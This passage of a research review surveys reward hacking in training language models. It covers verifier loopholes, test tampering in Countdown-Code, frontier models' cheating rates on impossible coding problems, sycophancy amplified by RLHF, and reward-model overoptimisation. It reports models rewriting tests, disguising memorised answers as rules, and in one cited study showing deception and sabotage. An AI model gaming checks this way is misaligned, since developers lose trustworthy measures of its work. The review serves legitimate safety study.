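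The runs were also short. Zhang's totals imply about 6,400 responses per run, so each task came up only about three times, which gives a policy little chance to learn a loophole that exists on one task. In contrast, the policies that Egashira and colleagues trained wrote 128,000 responses each, and a single trigger word worked on every problem.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Training can reinforce a shortcut much more often if it works on every task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies such a shortcut in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. It therefore also accepts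 a list of the eastbound trains by name, even though the list doesn't explain the labels and couldn't classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues expose these answers by renaming every train and car, leaving properties such as colour unchanged, and checking the same answer again. A real rule still works because it refers only to properties, while a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret. The table gives results for 1,000 puzzles, with accuracy on the hardest 250.

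| Model | Shortcuts | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues call the shortcut specific to RLVR-trained models because no model without that training used it. This claim is too strong if it means that RLVR generally produces the shortcut. Two OLMo-3 models had RLVR training and never used it, GPT-5 used it four times, and GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three quarters of all cases. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing OLMo-3 with version 3.1 is more informative because 3.1 had the same kind of RLVR training for longer, but 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles is a small effect.

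Some answers disguised the list as a rule, with conditions that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged concealment. But the answer had to be a rule, so a model trying to follow that format might write the same thing.

The paper's training experiment gives stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker as its reward and the other with the renaming check. With the simple checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, so an experiment that stopped at step 200 would have missed the problem. The training reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Each condition had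 only one run, but the two runs differed only in the verifier, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

### Tampering with the check

In many coding environments, the policy can change files as well as write an answer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) presents a small environment of this kind. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a test program determines the reward. The model can also earn the reward without solving the puzzle, by altering the problem or the test. A separate calculation, not used in training, checks whether the answer is right.

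Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles despite the loophole.

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Models fine-tuned on these examples almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their responses. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero.

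The same examples had little effect on some other models. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.2 3B's rate reached about 80% when at least 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples showed cheating. The loophole was identical in all these runs, but the examples changed how likely the policy was to try it, the condition earlier called reachability. The examples also influenced how the policy cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always tampered with the test, a method shown in some of the examples, while a 3B model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the problem.

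Other experiments also show that policies can come to rely on this kind of loophole. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses the same environment, with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, reports that a policy trained only on the test's result quickly learned to exploit the test. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar study in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of its tasks.

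Cheating also spread beyond the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests, and had a language model judge which passing solutions were cheating. The share judged to be cheating rose from 4% before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures are rough because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with people. The models fitted their code to the visible tests, which they had not done on the puzzles, so training on a verifier with a loophole can increase cheating even on tasks without that loophole.

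### Test-gaming by frontier models

No comparable training experiments exist for the largest commercial models, but researchers have measured how often the finished models cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as processing data and searching logs. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts, from skipping required steps to interfering with the evaluation. A run could count as an exploit even if its final answer was correct, so the results are not false-positive rates.

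Frontier laboratories also report some rates in the system cards they publish about new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test with coding problems that have no honest solution. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the figures are not current. The table shows them beside the results for small models.

| Model | Situation | Share that cheated |
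|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after examples and RL | Puzzles with a loophole it trained on | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after RL alone | Puzzles with a loophole it trained on | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Solvable tasks, standard / hard | 13.9% / 22.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | Solvable tasks, standard / hard | 11.8% / 19.6% |
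| Claude Opus 4.5 | Solvable tasks, standard / hard | 0% / 1.2% |

These rates measure different things. The Qwen models had trained on the exact loophole in the test. The impossible problems measure what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, so the 37.5% does not estimate how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rate fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Still, the figures show that gaming tests is not limited to small research models.

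Thaman's results also suggest, more weakly, that reinforcement learning contributes to exploitation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of standard tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so V3's lower rate could come from something R1-Zero lacked. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks, which shows that a model can be trained with reinforcement learning and still seldom cheat.

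Thaman cites more worrying direct evidence from Anthropic's own training, though without a comparable rate. In that study, a model that learned to game its coding environments during reinforcement learning also showed deception and behaviour resembling sabotage in some other tests.

### Resampling until a test passes

False positives can do damage even without training. Developers often have a model write several answers and keep one that passes the verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit the accuracy this method can reach. More attempts at a task make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct.

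Suppose a share a of the model's answers is correct, and let R = (1 − ρ₋)/ρ₊, the number of times more often the verifier accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. An accepted answer is then correct with probability

R·a / (R·a + 1 − a).

In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, a = 0.2 and R = 1/0.1 = 10, so accuracy is 2/2.8, or 71%, regardless of how many programs the model writes.

Training with the early-exit bug also stopped at 71%, for a related reason. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) proves that as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy under a fixed reward approaches the distribution that resampling produces. A persistent error therefore limits training and resampling to the same accuracy in this ideal case, although real training can end up lower. Random flips limit only resampling, because they average out in training.

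Many verifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the minimum score an answer needs to pass. A stricter threshold requires more attempts but may raise R. Dorner and colleagues prove that the eventual accuracy depends on R at the strictest thresholds. If R approaches 40 there, accuracy in the example approaches 91%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%. Results from a few attempts depend on lenient thresholds, so they cannot predict this limit, and two verifiers that perform equally well at first can later diverge.

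False positives cause little loss when there are few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the loss from N attempts, compared with using a verifier that makes no false positives, is at most N times the average false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points for five attempts, but for 100 attempts the bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit of repeated sampling by selecting programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and judging them with the extended ones. Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When using a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for extra attempts.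 Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

### What makes an error harmful

As in the arithmetic experiments, the initial error rate does not distinguish the harmless cases from the harmful ones. MBPP's weak tests rewarded wrong code from the first step, and the problem did not get worse. In Countdown-Code, the models cheated in almost none of their first responses, but some later cheated in nearly all their responses.

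| Weakness | Where one trick works | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests in MBPP | Usually one task | About 15% of rewarded programs fail stricter tests | No growth in 400 to 800 steps |
| Puzzle checker that tests only the labels | Every puzzle | No visible gap | Gap of 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500 |
| Test that the policy can change | Every puzzle | Almost no cheating | Up to 96% cheating |

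The clearest difference is scope, although no experiment has varied scope alone, and these studies also differ in their models, tasks and training.

GRPO reinforces shortcuts more strongly on tasks that are hard to solve honestly. In a group of eight responses, a shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65 if no other response earns a reward, but +0.38 if six others have solved the task. This agrees with Helff and colleagues, who found more than 90% of the shortcuts in the harder half of their puzzles. In Thaman's benchmark, all 13 models cheated more on the hard versions, although the available shortcuts were the same.

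Model size has no consistent effect in this evidence. GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the smaller GPT-5 nano, probably because it could solve more of the puzzles. In Countdown-Code, the models that cheated most after seeing a few examples were among the larger ones, with seven or eight billion parameters. A larger model can be better at both solving the task and finding shortcuts, so results from small models don't show which ability will matter more in frontier models.

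The evidence of harmlessness is the narrowest, since it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters working on short Python tasks. Even the 800-step runs repeated each task only about six times. A stronger model trained for many passes over the same tasks would have more chances to learn each task's loophole. Helff and colleagues' policy began to exploit a shortcut that worked on every puzzle only after about 250 steps, and a policy would probably take longer to learn a loophole confined to one task.

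## Evidence that policies exploit learned reward models

A policy can gain extra reward on thousands of tasks by exploiting a single feature that the reward model overvalues. To see whether this happens during training, researchers have to compare the reward with true quality at many stages. Having people judge that many responses is expensive, so the first careful measurements used a model in place of human judges.

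### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

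They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the weights never change. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy π₀, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y written by the new policy π.

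If the new policy drops responses that made up half of the old output and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues defined distance as d = √KL.

The proxy score kept climbing as d grew, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value:

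Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α governs the initial gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

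Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but the KL at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, and they warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

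The preference labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the gold model both produced them and defined the true reward. The decline therefore came entirely from the functions the proxies learned.

Errors that behave like independent noise cannot easily explain the decline either. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score still selects for a high gold score. When the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the average gold score rises by one point for every two points of proxy score and never falls, however high the proxy score gets. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true at the lengths in its training data.

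### Newer tests of the curves

The formula for reinforcement learning also describes policies trained on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in legal reasoning models. The decline reflected both a switch in the kind of output the policy produced and some loss of capability.

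In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They asked how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. In their theoretical model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL of K can then raise the average true reward by more than

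σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons give ln(601) = 6.4. Moving the policy beyond a KL of 6.4 can't raise this limit, though it can still do harm. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula does not tell a developer when to stop.

The experiment used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but for the larger ones the square root fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, and the same pattern held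 a little less tightly. They tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. Their results are evidence about how the peak depends on data, but they don't test the shape of the decline in a modern training run.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy only roughly predicts how well it will hold up in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study of language models trained to act as reward models. Versions that reasoned before judging did better on validation tests than versions that answered at once, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when policies trained against them. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models trained with increasing amounts of label noise, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of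 the result under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Shang and colleagues found correlations below 0.4 across 13 reward models. The correlations may be higher in the ten-model study because its models differed mainly in random label noise and shared most of their biases, so their accuracy reflected how much signal survived the noise.

### How a small tilt grows

Optimisation can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a strong habit in the policy. When training maximises the average reward minus c times the KL, the ideal result is

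π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/c).

A smaller coefficient c weakens the penalty, so training optimizes the policy more strongly for reward. If responses with some feature score Δ points higher than those without it, and scores are otherwise equal, the odds of the feature appearing are multiplied by e^(Δ/c).

For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' data implied a bonus of 0.18 points for jargon. The table applies the formula to a policy that initially uses jargon in 20% of its responses.

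| KL coefficient c | Responses with jargon | KL from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.15 |

The policy in the last row has moved about as far from its starting point as one that picks the best of eight responses. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent changes of this kind. The penalty is large for responses the starting policy hardly ever wrote, but a policy can develop a stylistic habit just by doing more often what it already did in one response out of five.

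The table describes the optimum for a feature with the same bonus on every prompt. Real runs usually stop before reaching it, and for many features the bonus varies by prompt.

### Agreement with mistaken users

Sycophancy is a bias whose direction changes with the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, ideal training changes that probability by

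p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/c) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting responses, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting policy almost always corrects the user, so a biased reward does little harm to a policy that is already sure of its facts.

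Under a strong KL penalty the condition becomes simpler: agreement grows if agreeing responses have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues trace that average back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response matter, and for these they define the bias statistic

B = the average of ln[P/(1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the sign of B is the sign of the gap in average score.

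B can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in 90% of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, yet B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Very light optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. But with c = 1 and a policy that initially agrees 20% of the time, agreement rises to 25%, because the optimum drops the dangerous responses and favours the remaining agreeing ones. Average scores therefore predict whether agreement will rise or fall only for small changes to the policy. Stronger optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring responses of each kind.

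To measure reward models' tilt toward agreeing with users, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a previous answer, such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

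They then applied best-of-n to a different policy. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. The PPO comparison covers only one pair of models, but the best-of-n result is convincing because the researchers had sorted the prompts beforehand, using another model's responses.

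The size of the preference for agreement is less certain. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone as well as agreement. The reward models were also older, although Fein and colleagues found that newer ones still favor agreement with some mistaken users.

Most prompts favored correction, so a reward model of this kind makes a policy more truthful in some conversations and more sycophantic in others. An average over all prompts can hide both changes.

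### Longer answers

Longer answers are the best-known side effect of training on preferences. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones, and Lamparth and colleagues cite later studies that found wordier policies after both RLHF and DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models and models held closer to their starting point relied more on length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length is evidently only one of several features that such training exploits.

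Training against a reward model does not always make responses much longer, however. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong recent reward model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four runs, responses grew from 192 to 204 tokens, or about 6%. The runs capped responses at 256 tokens, which left limited room for growth. The reward model may also have done little to encourage length, since several recent ones penalise padding. The evidence that reward models lengthen responses comes from an earlier generation and may not apply to every newer model.

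### Biases that training left alone

The same runs show more clearly that a policy can leave known biases unexploited. Fein and colleagues had shown that this reward model gives lower scores to hedged answers and favors agreement with some mistaken users. Yet the policy's average stated confidence was 0.81 before training and 0.80 after. When a user pushed back, the policy abandoned 65% of its correct answers before training and 58% after, so sycophancy, if anything, declined. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, stayed at 56%.

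Several explanations are possible. The runs were short and updated only a small set of added weights. The starting policy already deferred to users most of the time, which left little to gain. On ordinary prompts, other differences between responses may also have affected the score more than confidence did.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite an independent audit of this reward model, which tested 17 features by rewriting responses without changing their length. Ten of the features raised the reward model's score but lowered the rating from a strong language-model judge. These ten included invented details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words. The auditors cautioned that a policy would not necessarily learn such biases. For example, a policy may never write triple spaces, and so never be rewarded for them.

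A policy can begin to exploit a previously unused bias in the reward model when the reward changes. When Lamparth and colleagues added a strong length penalty, responses shrank to 170 tokens, but stated confidence rose to 0.84 and TriviaQA accuracy fell to 41%. They suggest that shorter answers leave out hedging, which the reward model scores lower. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change.

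Developers would like to know in advance which biases a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes previously published loopholes in language-model judges and tests which ones a policy exploits when it trains against a particular judge.

### Rare errors with enormous scores

The biases described so far change scores modestly and do harm because they are common. A reward model could also fail by giving enormous scores to very rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this danger depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

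A reward model's error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose a policy matches the starting policy except that a share α of its responses have an error of size x. If the starting policy produced such responses with a tiny probability q, the change raises the average reward by about αx and the KL divergence from the starting policy by about α · ln(α/q). The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/x³, with a light one, where q = e^(−x).

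| Error x | Share α | Added reward | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.003 | 100 |

Under the light tail, KL grows in proportion to the extra reward. Under the heavy tail, the policy in the second row has ten times the extra reward of the policy in the first row and about a fiftieth of the KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and a KL close to zero. Restricting the KL does not exclude these policies, and their responses are no better than the starting policy's because the policies are almost identical to it.

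If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty provably raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. Some of the optimisation still goes into increasing the error instead of the true reward.

The weakest assumption behind this guarantee is that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. For example, a bonus for length depends on a feature that also affects quality, so it can do harm even when the errors have light tails. If the guarantee's conditions held, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured could not occur at the optimum, so either at least one condition fails in practice or training missed the optimum.

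Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens also had light tails.

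Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, too little to justify the resulting KL divergence of 13.35.

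These tests measured the distribution of scores, not of errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if a heavy tail in the true reward cancelled them out. Aouad and colleagues assume in their theory that the true reward is normally distributed, but this assumption is not evidence about the tails of a reward model's errors. Afsharrad and colleagues found misrankings of up to 20 points, which are compatible with either light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors.

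### Why a 0-or-1 verifier has no tail

A programmatic verifier that returns 0 or 1 is wrong by at most 1. If wrong responses that it accepts make up a share α of a policy's responses, they add at most α to the average reward. To gain 0.3 from them, the policy has to produce them at least 30% of the time. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, because a rare response cannot score high enough to raise the average much.

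A bounded reward can still lead to serious harm, as the policies that collapsed on the word "python" show. The harm comes from how often the policy produces outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the pressure on the policy ends once the verifier accepts everything it produces. In the thousand-program example, that happens at a KL of ln(1/0.28) = 1.27 if the policy keeps only the accepted 28% of its first outputs, in their original proportions. With an unbounded score, a higher value may always exist somewhere, so the pressure may never end.

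Normalisation in GRPO gives reward models some of the same protection. If seven responses in a group of eight have equal scores and the eighth scores a million points higher, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it were the only response a verifier accepted. The effect of the error therefore depends on how often the policy samples such responses, not on the size of the error. Kwa and colleagues analyse the raw reward minus a KL penalty, so their warning applies more directly to training that keeps the size of the scores.

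### Compared with the exploitation of verifiers

The features that a reward model overvalues usually occur in ordinary responses, so training can reinforce them from the first step. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy score pulled ahead of the gold score while both were still rising, so exploitation began well before the gold score fell. A verifier loophole can instead go unused for a while and then spread, as in Countdown-Code and in Helff and colleagues' puzzles. Both patterns have exceptions. Egashira and colleagues' policies exploited near misses within 50 steps, while policies trained for 600 steps against Skywork's reward model barely exploited its best-known biases. The studies also differ in batch size, learning rate and task, so their step counts are only loosely comparable.

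Exploitation of a reward model can spread across prompts because the model gives the same bonus on many prompts and the policy learns a general habit. Missing unit tests rarely allow one exploit to work on many problems, but a test file that the policy can edit does. Cheating in Countdown-Code carried over to programming problems with no such file. Some reward model biases don't apply to every prompt; the tilt towards sycophancy, for example, is mixed. How widely an error is shared across prompts therefore predicts its spread better than whether the grader is a program or a neural network.

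Exploits of programmatic verifiers differ most clearly from exploits of learned reward models in how much a single response reveals. A programmer can recognise an early exit by reading the code, and renaming the trains exposes an answer that lists individual trains instead of stating a rule. An answer that contains jargon, however, may be a good answer for an expert. Only the rate of jargon across many answers shows that the policy has started to use it for reward, and reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 23% takes about 3,000 responses from each policy. Sycophancy falls in between, since a reader who knows the facts can see that an answer endorses a mistake but not whether training caused it.

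Researchers look for exploitation of learned graders in how scores change during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies on scores from a language-model judge and, every 20 steps, has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. A constant bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't explain a training score that rises while the stronger judge's score falls. That divergence is evidence of exploitation. The method misses exploitation of any bias the two judges share, because exploiting it raises both scores.

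## Rule-based and learned graders compared on the same tasks

Most studies of verifiers use mathematics, code or puzzles, while most studies of reward models use open-ended conversation. Differences between their results could therefore come from the tasks rather than the graders. A few studies avoid this by having both kinds of grader judge the same answers, or by training the same policy with each.

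### Error rates on the same answers

Cai and colleagues measured both kinds of grader on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that the language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model made more errors of both kinds even though it should recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, such as 12/36 where the key has 1/3. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. If half of a policy's answers are correct, 29% of the answers the language model rewards are wrong.

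One pair of graders cannot represent all rule-based and learned graders, and some learned graders err as answer matchers do, rejecting many correct solutions but accepting few incorrect ones. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM had a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. This pattern is partly due to the cut-off used to turn its scores into verdicts, since a lower cut-off would accept more solutions, both correct and incorrect. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among language models that judged about 4,000 expert-level science and mathematics questions. Models trained specifically to verify answers were the most accurate but rejected valid variants of the correct answer, while general-purpose models accepted more variants but risked more false positives.

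### One policy, several graders

The most complete comparison is *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025), which tested graders on fixed answers and then trained policies with them. The first test used 8,000 model answers to questions from four mathematics datasets, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall, which equals 1 − ρ₋, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. On answers from a strong reasoning model, three common rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on every dataset. Their recall averaged between 86% and 93% and was lower for answers from stronger models. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance, recall was only 35% to 58%.

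The better learned verifiers recovered many of the correct answers that rule-based checkers missed. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics datasets for the rules, a small language model called general-verifier had a recall of 95.8%, compared with 87.7% for the best rule-based checker, and its precision was only slightly lower. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no special training as a verifier, had a lower recall than that checker on the same data, at 72.1%.

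Huang and colleagues fine-tuned that model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. These gains are imprecise because at least one dataset seems to have had few correct answers among those rejected. Random guessing on that dataset had a recall of 30% instead of the expected 50%.

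They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. In these runs, the learned verifier judged only answers that the rules had rejected. The table gives results for the best checkpoint of each run. The first two columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last shows accuracy on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

| Reward | DeepScaleR data | Skywork-OR1 data | WebInstruct-Verified data |
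|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Each figure in the bottom row comes from the run's best point, so the row doesn't show the later collapse. On DeepScaleR, the training reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged after about 450 steps, while the reward GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. The same divergence began at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. Fine-tuning had trained the verifier to match GPT-4o's judgements of ordinary answers, but not of the answers the policy came to write.

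The model without fine-tuning was less accurate on fixed answers than the fine-tuned one, but it gave a better result, 57.3% on DeepScaleR, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's. Gupta and Joshi report a milder mismatch between accuracy and training results, in which a verifier far more accurate than math-verify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

The benefit of a learned verifier also depends on the form of the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained policies with rule-based and learned verifiers and found that a strong learned verifier matters much more when answers are hard to verify. Many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers, which rules can compare reliably.

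### Generative and discriminative verifiers

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while a discriminative verifier gives the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds on 471 problems with 13 types of fake answer. Their fine-tuned generative verifier accepted 35.0% of answers that began with a misleading claim of correctness, and general-verifier, which is also generative, accepted 22.1%. The discriminative verifier xVerify-3B accepted 0.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that discriminative verifiers resist fake answers better because they don't write out reasoning that a fake answer could steer.

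They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems reached 21.7%. No other verifier they used on DeepScaleR led to higher accuracy on those problems.

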